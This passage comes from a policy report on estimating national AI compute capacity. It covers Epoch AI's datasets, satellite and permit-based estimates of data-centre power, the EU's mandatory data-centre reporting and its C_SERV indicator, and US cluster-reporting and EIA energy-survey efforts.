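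The study suggests that true national capacity is likely five to ten times the recorded total. For the United States, that would be 4.25 million to 8.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. The same adjustment could greatly overstate a small country's capacity. Suppose the dataset includes the country's government machine, with 2,000 accelerators, but omits a private cluster with another 2,000. The true total is 4,000, but multiplying the recorded figure by five or ten gives 10,000 or 20,000. This error is likely wherever the state owns most of the recorded capacity, because governments publish much more about their machines than companies do.

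The low coverage also makes trends uncertain. China's share appeared to rise from about 20% in 2019 to 40% in early 2022 before falling to 15%, but Pilz and colleagues do not know whether the peak was real. Outsiders can't easily check the Chinese entries because the researchers withhold the machines' names and sources, fearing that the sources will disappear. The public file also rounds Chinese figures to one significant digit, which can change a value by as much as a third.

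Epoch AI now marks the dataset as deprecated on its *GPU clusters* page and directs readers to a newer database of data centres.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images and permits

The newer database starts with buildings rather than announcements of machines. Epoch AI finds possible sites through news, company statements and its own earlier research, then examines them in satellite images. Modern AI data centres have large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish them from warehouses and factories. When staff read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

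Permits add details that a photograph cannot show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American companies normally need an air quality permit for them, and the application usually gives their number and power. Some applications also include site plans. The generators' total power is often close to the data centre's maximum power draw, though this rule has become less reliable for the largest sites.

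Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing equipment the building can support:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and width of the fans, and the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, staff counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW at standard conversion rates.

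Epoch AI then converts IT power into a number of chips, much as the electricity-based formula does. If the owner has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. For chips other than Nvidia's, it multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the equipment, whereas Pilz and colleagues used 2.03. The lower factor gives about 17% more chips for the same IT power.

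### How accurate the estimates are

Where Epoch AI had another estimate of a site's power or cooling, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that value. This test favours the model, because the group had adjusted it using some of the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a data centre listed at 100 MW would probably have between 71 and 140 MW.

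Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Several kinds of evidence help catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six figures for total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

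Estimates of chip counts are less certain than estimates of power, because they also depend on guessing the right chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia almost entirely by inference. The group judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because spinning fans had left coloured smears in the satellite image. The following March, it saw what looked like water vapour above the cooling towers. By August 2026 two more buildings appeared to be running, and the group estimated that the whole site had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The computing figure is low because the group assumed that Huawei's Ascend chips fill the site. If the same 170 MW supplied equipment as efficient as that at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, it would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

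Chip efficiency even changes which site ranks first. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana as the largest by IT power, at 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

Other analysts sometimes reach different results. Epoch AI found that New Carlisle was the first site to reach 1 GW, whereas SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to the industry newsletter *Data Centers 2026*. The reason for the difference is hard to determine because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that they lack detail on how to interpret the images. A statistical office repeating the work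 would have to train its own analysts.

### Coverage and blind spots

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute. This is much higher than the supercomputer dataset's coverage, but the 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%. The world total could therefore be about 1.3 to 3.3 times the capacity Epoch AI has located. Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the sites in its database with its own estimates of chip sales, so errors in either affect the result.

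Coverage has grown slowly in recent months. In September the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By late November it covered 96 sites with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power. Its share of world capacity rose by only about two percentage points, presumably because the world total was also growing.

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites elsewhere to reduce this imbalance, but many data centres below 100 MW are still missing, and a small country might have nothing larger. Permits are also harder to find in some countries than in others. Even in the United States, the cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside.

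A national government could do this work better than Epoch AI can. Its local authorities already hold the building and pollution permits, including ones they do not put online, and the grid operator knows how much power each site has requested. With those records, the government could find most large data centres in its territory and use satellite images mainly to see which buildings were finished. It could also use the results to check what companies report, but it would still have to find out which chips the data centres contain.

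### Quantity, location, owner and use

The three methods provide different information about the same chips.

| Method | Quantity | Location | Owner | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud listings | Chip models on offer, but no numbers | Region or zone, usually near a named city | The cloud provider | Open to paying customers, whose identity and work remain unknown |
| Supercomputer dataset | Chips and speed, for the machines that researchers could find | The country, and often the site | Named in most public reports | Occasionally a known training run |
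| Satellite images and permits | IT power, with chips mostly estimated from it | Exact | Usually known, though sometimes uncertain | Often secret, especially where several companies rent space or chips |

Satellite images and permits are the best of these methods for estimating the AI compute on a country's territory, at least where the data centres are large. Cloud listings are better for showing what local researchers and firms can rent. The supercomputer dataset is now most useful as a historical record and for information on government machines. Chip sales give a better world total than any of these methods, but they show much less about where the chips are.

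An office that combined the methods would have to avoid counting the same chips twice. A Microsoft data centre could appear in a satellite survey as a building, in the supercomputer dataset as a cluster and in the cloud listings as part of a region. The listings would not add to the chip count in that case, but they could show whether customers can rent that type of chip in that region.

The results for Malaysia are far apart. In the 2023 pilot, it had one cloud region, which offered only V100s. By November 2026, DayOne's Nusajaya data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor was the fifth-largest site by IT power in Epoch AI's data, with 473 MW. Much of the difference could be due to construction in the three years between the counts. But even an up-to-date cloud listing would not include the size of the Johor site, and a satellite image cannot show how much of it a Malaysian university could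 use.

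## Mandatory reporting by data centre operators in the European Union

European Union law requires operators to report each data centre's power, so governments do not have to estimate it from the cooling towers. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 imposes this duty, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. Legislators wanted the information for energy policy, so most of the required data concern electricity, water and waste heat. Two of the figures, installed IT power and C_SERV (a measure of the combined performance of a data centre's servers), also bear on AI compute.

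The reporting duty applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. That is enough to power about 360 H100-class chips at 1.4 kW each, so a single site below the threshold would add little to a national total. Member states can set a lower threshold, and Germany has set it at 300 kW.

The company that runs a data centre must report on it, regardless of who owns the machines. It may be an enterprise operator, which serves only its own company's needs; a colocation operator, which provides the building; or a co-hosting operator, which provides both the building and the machines and lets customers run their own services on them. Operators report each physical site separately, so the scheme counts data centres by the territory they are in.

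The first reports were due by 15 September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May, and each report covers the previous calendar year. Operators use a national reporting system if their country has one, and otherwise enter the figures directly into a European database.

### What operators report

The table lists the indicators most relevant to computing capacity.

| Indicator | What the operator reports | Published national total? |
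|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | Nominal power of servers, storage and network equipment, averaged over the year | Yes |
| C_SERV | Combined performance of servers at the end of the year | No |
| C_STOR | Storage capacity in petabytes at the end of the year | No |
| Total energy consumption | Energy used by the whole site over the year | Yes |
| IT energy consumption | Energy used by the computing equipment over the year | No, but it goes into the published average PUE |
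| Data traffic | Data moving in and out, and the bandwidth available for it | No |

No question asks how many accelerators a site has, which models they are, or how much of the power serves AI.

Installed IT power is the most useful of the published figures, but an operator that cannot determine the power of its installed equipment may instead report the maximum load the building could support. A building with power and cooling for 20 MW but only 8 MW of machines could therefore be reported as either 8 MW or 20 MW. The operator must state which figure it used, but the published total combines both. Installed IT power is also reported as a yearly average, which understates the year-end capacity of fast-growing sites. A data centre that grew steadily from 10 MW in January to 50 MW in December would report 30 MW.

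### How C_SERV works

C_SERV is the sum of all the servers' performance scores under SERT, the efficiency test that governments use for servers. Operators can use the scores that manufacturers must already declare under EU ecodesign rules, so they do not have to run the test themselves. An operator that has 1,000 servers with a declared score of 40 each and 500 with a score of 60 each has a C_SERV of 70,000. The regulation does not specify a unit for C_SERV, and there is no standard way to convert it to FLOP/s.

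Operators often buy servers in configurations that the manufacturer has not declared. For these servers, they can estimate a score from declared configurations, ask the manufacturer for a figure, look up the processor's part number in a table of test results, or apply a recognised calculation to a large set of measurements. If no recognised method exists, they use the score of the closest declared configuration. All of these methods rely on SERT results, many of which come from the companies that sell the servers.

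C_SERV is a reasonable indicator of ordinary computing but a very poor one of AI compute, because SERT does not test accelerators. Suppose a site has 1,000 ordinary servers that draw 0.5 kW each and 100 AI servers with eight H100s each. If all the servers have similar central processors, the AI servers account for about 9% of C_SERV but, at 1.4 kW per H100, nearly 70% of the power.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consulting firm EY and two research institutes prepared, warned that the definition of C_SERV might be too loose and that the indicator did not capture the speed of servers with GPUs. None of its final recommendations proposes a measure that would capture this speed.

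C_SERV also leaves out most older machines. *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), a guide from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), notes that reporting is mandatory only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024, the day the regulation took effect. Operators may include older servers, and they have to estimate what percentage of their computer room floor the figure covers. If a country replaced a fifth of its servers each year, the mandatory part of C_SERV would cover about half of them by the end of 2026 and all of them by mid-2029. The national figure would rise until then even if the country's capacity stayed the same.

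The wording on dates is also confused. Operators have to count the servers in place on 31 December of the "reporting year", which elsewhere in the regulation means the year in which they submit the report. Taken literally, this required them to report in September 2024 the servers they would have that December. The Commission presumably meant the last day of the year that the report covers. On that reading, the first round described equipment in place at the end of 2023, and operators did not have to include any servers in C_SERV.

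### Colocation operators and other people's servers

Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centres that reported in the first round. Their operators often have no list of their customers' machines. The customers know what they have installed, but the regulation does not require them to report anything. Contracts may also forbid operators from passing on what they do know.

The regulation offers colocation operators three ways around this:

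- **Anonymous collection:** an operator can set up an internal system through which customers submit their figures without giving their names.
- **Extrapolation:** an operator with data on at least 90% of the installed power of its new servers can scale the result up to 100%.
- **Partial reporting:** in the first two rounds, an operator without enough data could report what it had and estimate the share of floor area covered.

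Extrapolation is straightforward when the missing servers resemble the rest. If customers with 9 MW of new servers report a combined score of 900,000, and the remaining 1 MW is unknown, the operator reports 1,000,000. If the missing customer runs an AI cluster, this will probably overstate C_SERV, because the cluster has few central processors for the power it uses, and the figure would still omit its accelerators. The operator also needs to know the total power of all the new servers to tell whether it has reached 90%, and it would have to get that from the same customers.

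Floor area is a worse basis for scaling up because AI servers use far more power per square metre than ordinary servers. A figure that covers 80% of the floor area could therefore leave out most of the computing.

### Which totals the public can see

Annex IV of the regulation lists what the database publishes for each member state and for the EU as a whole. The list includes the number of reporting data centres, their distribution by size, their total installed IT power, their energy and water consumption, and averages for four sustainability measures, such as PUE. It does not include C_SERV, the scheme's only direct measure of server performance, so the public cannot see a national total for it.

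Each member state can see the individual reports from its own territory, and the Commission can see all of them, but both must keep them confidential. A ministry could therefore calculate its own national C_SERV and compare C_SERV with installed power at each site. A data centre with high installed power and a low C_SERV is probably using the power for something that SERT does not measure, most likely accelerators. This comparison would identify AI data centres without a new questionnaire, but only where C_SERV covered nearly all of a site's servers.

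### The first round

By June 2025, 770 data centres had reported for the first round. The consultants put the response rate at 35%, based on an estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU.

The report's conclusion describes the 770 data centres that reported as 35% of those eligible, but nobody knows how many are eligible. The total of 2,199 came largely from a commercial directory with voluntary listings, supplemented by national associations and other sources, and includes sites of all sizes. Only 608 of the 770 had reported power above the 500 kW threshold for mandatory reporting. The response rate among data centres required to report would be about 55% if half of the 2,199 were above the threshold, and 28% if all of them were.

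Response varied greatly by country. The table shows seven member states. The last column is the year's total energy consumption divided by installed IT power, which gives the hours at full power that would account for that energy.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Response | Installed IT power (MW) | Hours at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 947 | 4,900 |
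| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 1,311 | 1,800 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 103 | 5,600 |
| Greece | 20 | 6 | 30% | 1.8 | 20,700 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 316 | 4,500 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 114 | 5,600 |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% | none | none |

Cyprus, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia also had no usable data. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had only one reporting data centre, so each country's national total is the figure for a single site.

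The consultants attributed the gaps to several causes. Some national authorities were late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system for collecting the data. Colocation operators lacked their customers' figures. The reporting website also caused trouble. At a workshop, 75% of the 71 people who answered a question about it rated the experience difficult or fairly difficult. A more lasting problem is that no complete register of data centre operators exists, so authorities cannot easily tell who has failed to report.

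C_SERV has no published response rate. The consultants received only indicators selected because they were necessary for the sustainability analysis and raised no privacy concerns, and C_SERV was not among them. People outside the Commission and national authorities therefore do not know how many operators supplied it or how accurately.

### How reliable the figures were

The report concludes that around 80% of the data is reliable, but its detailed results give 76.8%, and even that seems slightly too high. The consultants checked whether four ratios fell within plausible ranges, and 183 of the 770 data centres failed one of the checks. If a data centre had to pass all four to count as reliable, at most 76% could have done so.

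The most important check for measuring capacity divides energy consumption by installed power, as in the last column of the table. A result above 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year, means that the equipment used more energy than it could have at full power all year. A result below 50 hours means that it hardly ran. Only 68.7% of the entries passed this check. For estimating AI compute from installed power, that figure is a better guide to data quality than the headline 80%.

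Some errors were probably unit mistakes. About 21 data centres reported more installed power in kilowatts than yearly consumption in kilowatt-hours, which would mean they ran for less than an hour. An operator that entered watts instead of kilowatts would overstate its power a thousandfold.

Errors like this may explain why the report's figures for installed power contradict each other. It gives an average of 17.1 MW per data centre and an EU total of 3,739 MW. About 720 data centres supplied a power figure, so that average would imply a total of over 12,000 MW. The consultants may have removed extreme values from the total but not from the average. The median, which a few extreme values barely affect, was 1.3 MW.

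The French total also looks doubtful. France reported more installed power than Germany but about half the energy consumption. If French equipment ran for as many hours as equipment in the rest of the EU, its energy consumption would imply about 500 MW of installed power, not the 1,311 MW reported. Operators may have reported the full capacity of buildings that were still mostly empty, or a few large entries may be wrong. Since France accounts for 35% of the EU total, correcting its figure could lower that total by more than a fifth.

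In Greece, all six reporting data centres gave their energy consumption, but only four gave their power, so the two totals cover different groups of sites.

### What missing reports do to a national total

A response rate based on the number of data centres is a poor measure of how much capacity is missing. Suppose a country has eight data centres of 1 MW and two of 50 MW, for a total of 108 MW. If only the eight small ones report, the response rate is 80% but the reported capacity is 8 MW. If only the two large ones report, the response rate is 20% but the reported capacity is 100 MW. Estimating national capacity by dividing reported capacity by the response rate would give 10 MW in the first case and 500 MW in the second.

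Data centres vary widely in size. In the first reporting round, 55 sites reported more than 10 MW each, while 325 reported between 0.5 and 2 MW. Leaving out one 200 MW site would therefore affect the total more than leaving out a hundred sites of ordinary size.

The published figures therefore cannot support a ranking of countries. Ireland appears to have three times as much IT power as the Netherlands, but only 15% of Irish data centres reported. The true ratio could be larger or smaller, depending on which sites are missing. Trends are unreliable for the same reason. If Ireland's response rate rose to 60% in a later round, its reported total could double even if operators installed no new servers.

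An industry estimate gives a rough idea of the gap between reported and total capacity. Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion* cites EUDCA figures that put European IT power at 10,539 MW in 2023 and 14,784 MW in 2025. The EU's reported total for 2023 is about 35% of the EUDCA figure for that year. Dividing the reported total by the response rate gives nearly 10,700 MW. The close match with EUDCA's figure is probably a coincidence, because EUDCA's "Europe" may include countries outside the EU and the calculation assumes that the data centres that did not report have the same average size as those that did.

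Even with a complete total for IT power, estimating AI compute would require knowing what share of that power served AI. If 10% of the reported 3,739 MW had served H100-class chips, it would have supported about 267,000 of them, and 40% would have supported nearly 1.1 million. The scheme collects no data that would directly narrow this range.

### Later rounds

Operators have since had two more reporting deadlines, in May 2025 and May 2026. The European Commission completed the 2025 round, but most of what outsiders know about the quality of the data still comes from the 2024 round. In spring 2026, the Commission offered an online dashboard of aggregated data and an analysis of the 2024 round, and it promised a further assessment.

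A second report from the same consultants used data from 748 data centres. According to Borderstep Institute's *Assessment of next steps to promote the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a summary from one of the institutes involved, the consultants recommended at least one more round of data collection and plausibility checks on the entries. They evidently thought the existing data needed improvement, even for energy ratings.

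### The 2026 revision

The Commission's next step was a rating scheme that gives each reporting data centre a public label. The draft text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), came out for comment in March 2026. It would also change the reporting rules:

- Operators of data centres below 500 kW, or still under construction, could report voluntarily.
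- The database would check entries and warn users about likely errors.
- Member states would have until 15 August each year to check reports and confirm that reporting was complete.
- Colocation operators could go on submitting partial figures for C_SERV and storage indefinitely, where the original rules allowed this only for the first two rounds.

The last change sets back the measurement of capacity. It allows for the possibility that colocation operators may never obtain their customers' data and removes the deadline that might have prompted them to try.

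The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) delete the data traffic indicators but leave C_SERV unchanged, with no provision for accelerators. The Commission explained that the traffic indicators would not appear on the label and were creating difficulties for parts of the industry. Operators had complained about them during the consultations, in which Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and large colocation companies took part. Some operators had also suggested dropping indicators of customers' IT equipment, so C_SERV may have come close to being deleted too.

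Under the draft, a label would show a data centre's name, operator, location, size category, and energy and water ratings, but not C_SERV or the exact installed power. Labels would give researchers an official list of reporting sites to compare with satellite surveys and commercial directories. But the size categories are too broad for a good estimate of capacity, because the largest includes everything above 10 MW. Counting each data centre in the first round at the lower limit of its category, the categories from 500 kW upwards add up to only about 1,240 MW, a third of the reported total.

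The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026, according to *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), written for the technology trade association CCIA. Adoption did not bring the scheme into force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then had two months to scrutinise it, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The newspaper reported that the first labels should appear in 2027 and that the Commission planned a review by the end of 2028. The March draft had set the review for March 2029, so the Commission changed at least one detail before adoption.

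That review may be the next opportunity to measure accelerators. The draft's list of additions to consider includes energy performance indicators for computing equipment and audits of the reported data. The indicators would not give a national total on their own, but a test that covered AI servers could provide the performance figures that C_SERV lacks.

Other legislation could come sooner. The Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards for data centres until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027, according to *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026). It has also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI capabilities. Under the draft rating rules, the Act would use the ratings to assess data centres' sustainability. The draft rules mention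 no new duty under the Act to report computing capacity, although such a duty would have to appear in the Act itself.

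## Reporting to the United States government

The United States has tried two ways of getting data from the companies that run AI hardware. In 2023 the government began to require reports on large computing clusters, but a new president revoked that requirement in January 2025. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, is now preparing to ask data centres about their electricity. The 2023 requirement would have measured computing speed at a few very large sites, while the EIA's survey would reach many more sites but might not cover chips.

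### The 2023 order and the cluster proposal

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told companies to report the training of very large AI models and the possession of any "large-scale computing cluster". Owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, which is most of the information a national inventory needs. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which officials had mentioned in 2021 as a way to compel replies to the semiconductor questionnaire.

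The order set reporting thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department could write permanent ones. A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. A model had to be reported if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed the permanent rule. It raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second and kept the computing threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, but specified that the rating must exclude sparsity. Excluding sparsity doubles the number of H100s needed to reach the computing threshold, from about 25,300 at Nvidia's highest advertised rating, which is sparse and 8-bit, to about 50,500 at the dense 8-bit rating.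 At the dense 16-bit rating, it takes about 101,000. The bureau did not specify a precision, so two companies with 60,000 H100s each could have disagreed about whether they had to report.

Companies would have filed quarterly reports that included clusters and training runs planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Most of the topics it listed concerned models, including their training plans, security, safety test results and who held their weights. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It invited comments until 11 October 2024 on the quarterly schedule, data storage and the thresholds.

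The main legal dispute was over the Defense Production Act. Critics argued that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise commercial AI. Defenders replied that it lets the government survey the industrial base, and that the Commerce Department had used it for decades to question other industries. Their argument is stronger for clusters than for models, because asking how many advanced machines a country has, and where, resembles an ordinary industrial survey, while demanding a company's safety test results does not.

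As a way to measure national capacity, the proposal had two weaknesses unrelated to its legality. The first was its high threshold. A company with four separate clusters of 40,000 H100s would not have had to report any of its 160,000 chips, because each cluster was below the threshold by the dense 8-bit rating. The second was that the duty to report fell on American companies, including their foreign branches, as well as on people in the United States, so a cluster that an American company owned in Norway could have been reportable. A total based on the reports would have combined capacity in the United States with American-owned capacity abroad, unless the bureau used the clusters' locations to separate them.

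Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Three days later he told agencies to review their actions under it and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy. The Commerce Department had not yet issued a final rule, so its proposed rule no longer had an order to carry out. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could start again, though it would probably need new thresholds because chips have become much faster.

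### A survey that failed and three pilots

EIA first tried to collect energy data from computing companies in 2024, when it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners. Miners' data centres run specialised chips that do no AI work. The journalist Kearney reports that EIA halted the survey after a lawsuit in which miners called it rushed and invasive.

Tristan Abbey, who became head of EIA in September 2025, chose to begin with voluntary pilots. EIA (2026) announced the first three on 25 March, covering Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC area. The agency identified 196 companies operating data centres in these places. It used web questionnaires in the two states and in-person interviews around the capital to ask about energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, "server metrics" and cooling.

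On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged EIA to go further. Their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) called for mandatory annual reporting. They wanted data on hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices data centres pay, and the energy use of AI servers compared with that of general cloud computing. They also asked EIA to make the information public.

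They argued that EIA already had the legal power it needed. A 1974 law requires anyone operating facilities engaged in "major energy consumption" to supply the data the agency specifies. This is a firmer basis than the Defense Production Act was for the cluster proposal, because the law's purpose is to collect energy data. It is also narrower, since EIA can easily justify asking about the electricity a server uses but would find it harder to justify asking which company's model was running on it.

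### One data centre per company

EIA asked each company in the pilots to report on "at least one" data centre in the target region. It did not specify in its announcement who would choose the site. If the companies chose, the results could be badly biased.

Suppose a company has one AI data centre of 100 MW and four ordinary ones of 5 MW each, totalling 120 MW. If it reports an ordinary site, an analyst who multiplies that figure by five will estimate 25 MW, about a fifth of the true total. If it reports the AI site, the estimate will be 500 MW. If EIA chose the site at random, the estimate would still be wrong for this company, but the errors would cancel out over many companies. They would not cancel out if most companies chose the same kind of site, and companies have reasons to do so. An older site probably has better records, competitors would learn less from its figures, and a company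 that cares about its reputation might prefer to report its most efficient building.

If EIA has a list of sites with a rough size for each, it could fix this problem by asking every company to report its largest data centre in the region and one chosen at random from the rest. In the example, the company would report 100 MW for its largest site and 5 MW for the other. The analyst would multiply only the second figure by four, which gives the correct total of 120 MW.

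Bias matters less for the pilots' main purpose, which was to test whether companies could understand and answer the questions. EIA (2026) told Warren in a letter of 9 April that the results would not be official statistics but that it could use them in published research. Readers of that research would need to know how the companies had picked their sites.

There are no published response rates. EIA had asked for replies to the first three pilots by May, and planned to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by 30 September. In late November, Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from any of the pilots. A Texas survey about water use suggests the response may have been poor. In *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*, Martinez (2026) reported that less than a third of companies had answered a state agency's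 questions. Water is a sensitive subject in Texas and EIA is a different body, so this is only a rough guide.

### Voluntary or mandatory

EIA argued for voluntary pilots partly on procedural grounds. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before putting the same questions to ten or more people or companies. EIA already had a general approval for testing questionnaires, which let it start quickly but required that replies be voluntary. EIA also argued that pilots were the cheapest way to learn which questions would produce good data in a mandatory survey. To reduce the work, it gave each site only some of the questions.

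The cryptocurrency survey supports this argument, since EIA used its strongest powers with little preparation and the survey collapsed. Kearney quotes Abbey describing the new approach as a "patchwork quilt" of partial findings that would eventually lead to a regular survey.

The senators objected that the pilots were "entirely voluntary", covered only a fraction of American data centres, and requested information on as little as one site per company (Senator Warren's office, press release, 15 April 2026). This criticism is right for a count of national capacity, because a voluntary survey misses the companies with the most to hide, and one very large site can add more to the total than a hundred ordinary ones.

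Mandatory reporting alone would not solve the problem. In the first round of the European Union's mandatory scheme, only about 35% of the estimated number of data centres reported. Some causes of that low response would be weaker in the United States, because EIA is a single national agency that does not depend on 27 governments to set up their systems on time, and it already runs compulsory surveys of electricity companies. However, it would have the same difficulty compiling a complete list of data centres, and US colocation operators know no more about their customers' servers than European ones do.

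The senators' press release also said EIA had "announced plans to perform a mandatory survey". The agency's letter was more cautious. Abbey called the pilots a necessary step towards "a nationwide mandatory survey", but wrote only that, after evaluating them, "we currently plan to develop a mandatory survey(s)". The letter did not promise to run one and gave no date.

### Form EIA-872

EIA published its proposal for a national survey on 27 November 2026. The Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, or Form EIA-872, would collect data every year from data centres with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026. EIA is accepting comments until 26 January 2027.

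The proposal does not settle whether companies would have to reply, and EIA has yet to publish the form and its instructions. According to Voltgrid News, the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, cites the Paperwork Reduction Act but does not state whether the survey is mandatory. That act applies to both voluntary and mandatory surveys. EIA would run the survey as part of its statistics on energy use in commercial buildings, where its main survey has been voluntary for building owners. However, EIA told Congress in its letter to Warren that it plans to make a survey of this kind mandatory.

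The notice describes the subject as "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but does not list the questions, which could cover anything from the age of the building to the number of servers. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a federal law on statistical confidentiality.

A data centre for this purpose is a building, or a clearly separate part of one, that mainly houses computing equipment, together with its power and cooling systems. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that a campus of several buildings with shared power and cooling would also have to report. An operator therefore could not avoid reporting by dividing a large site into buildings that each fall below the threshold. Because part of a building can also count as a data centre, the same servers will be counted twice if a colocation operator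 reports its whole building and a tenant reports its own hall in it, unless the instructions specify which of them should file.

EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend 12,200 hours on it in total, or about 8.7 hours each. At EIA's assumed rate of $94.94 an hour, that costs around $830 per respondent. A respondent could be a company or a site. EIA probably means one form per site, because 8.7 hours seems reasonable for one site but far too low for a cloud provider with a hundred sites.

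The table compares the survey with the Commerce Department's abandoned proposal. The chip counts assume H100s and are calculated from dense 8-bit ratings for the cluster threshold and from 1.4 kW per chip for the survey.

| | Cluster proposal (2024) | Form EIA-872 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | American companies, and people in the United States, with a qualifying cluster or training run | Data centres |
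| Threshold | 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,500 chips | 1 MW of IT design capacity, or about 700 chips |
| Expected respondents | At most 15 companies | About 1,400 |
| Frequency | Quarterly, including plans for the next six months | Yearly, for the previous year |
| Information on AI compute | Whether a cluster exceeds the threshold, with more detail on request | None confirmed |
| Estimated work | About 5,000 hours a year in total | 12,200 hours a year in total |

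Complying with the cluster proposal would have taken each of 15 companies over 300 hours a year, compared with fewer than nine for each respondent to the energy survey. But those companies were among the richest in the world, and the bureau's questions about models would presumably have taken most of the time. A request for only the location and chip count of each cluster would have been much easier to answer, since any company that buys 50,000 accelerators has a record of them.

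One disadvantage of the energy survey is its delay. A data centre that opens in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey, and EIA would then need time to publish the results. The stock of chips is growing so fast that a figure over a year old could miss a large part of it.

### What electricity data would reveal about AI compute

Voltgrid News reports that, according to the EIA, no source now comprehensively measures data centres' electricity use. An accurate national figure would put an upper limit on the amount of AI hardware in the country, because accelerators cannot use more electricity than the data centres that house them. A series of such figures would also show where capacity was growing.

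The upper limit is loose because the AI share of the electricity would still be unknown. For example, a data centre might use 438,000 megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 50 MW, with an overhead of 14% on top of the computing load. It could be running about 31,000 H100-class chips at full power all year, about 47,000 at two thirds of full power, or none.

In its letter, EIA also listed floor area, year of construction, type of data centre and cooling systems among the pilots' topics. Racks of recent accelerators concentrate so much heat that they usually need liquid cooling. A new, liquid-cooled building with 40 MW of equipment in a space where older data centres would have 10 MW is almost certainly an AI site. EIA could use these answers to sort the sites into likely AI data centres and others, then publish each group's electricity use without identifying anyone.

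"Server metrics" might be more useful still, depending on what EIA means by the term. A simple count of servers would be of little use, because a server with eight H100s and one with none would count the same. Asking for the number of servers with accelerators, or for the number of accelerators by model, would give the government the input that outside researchers most need. EIA could justify the question on energy grounds, because a data centre's power draw depends heavily on which chips it contains. The question would also be easiest to add now, before the agency has fixed the form and companies have built their reporting systems around it.

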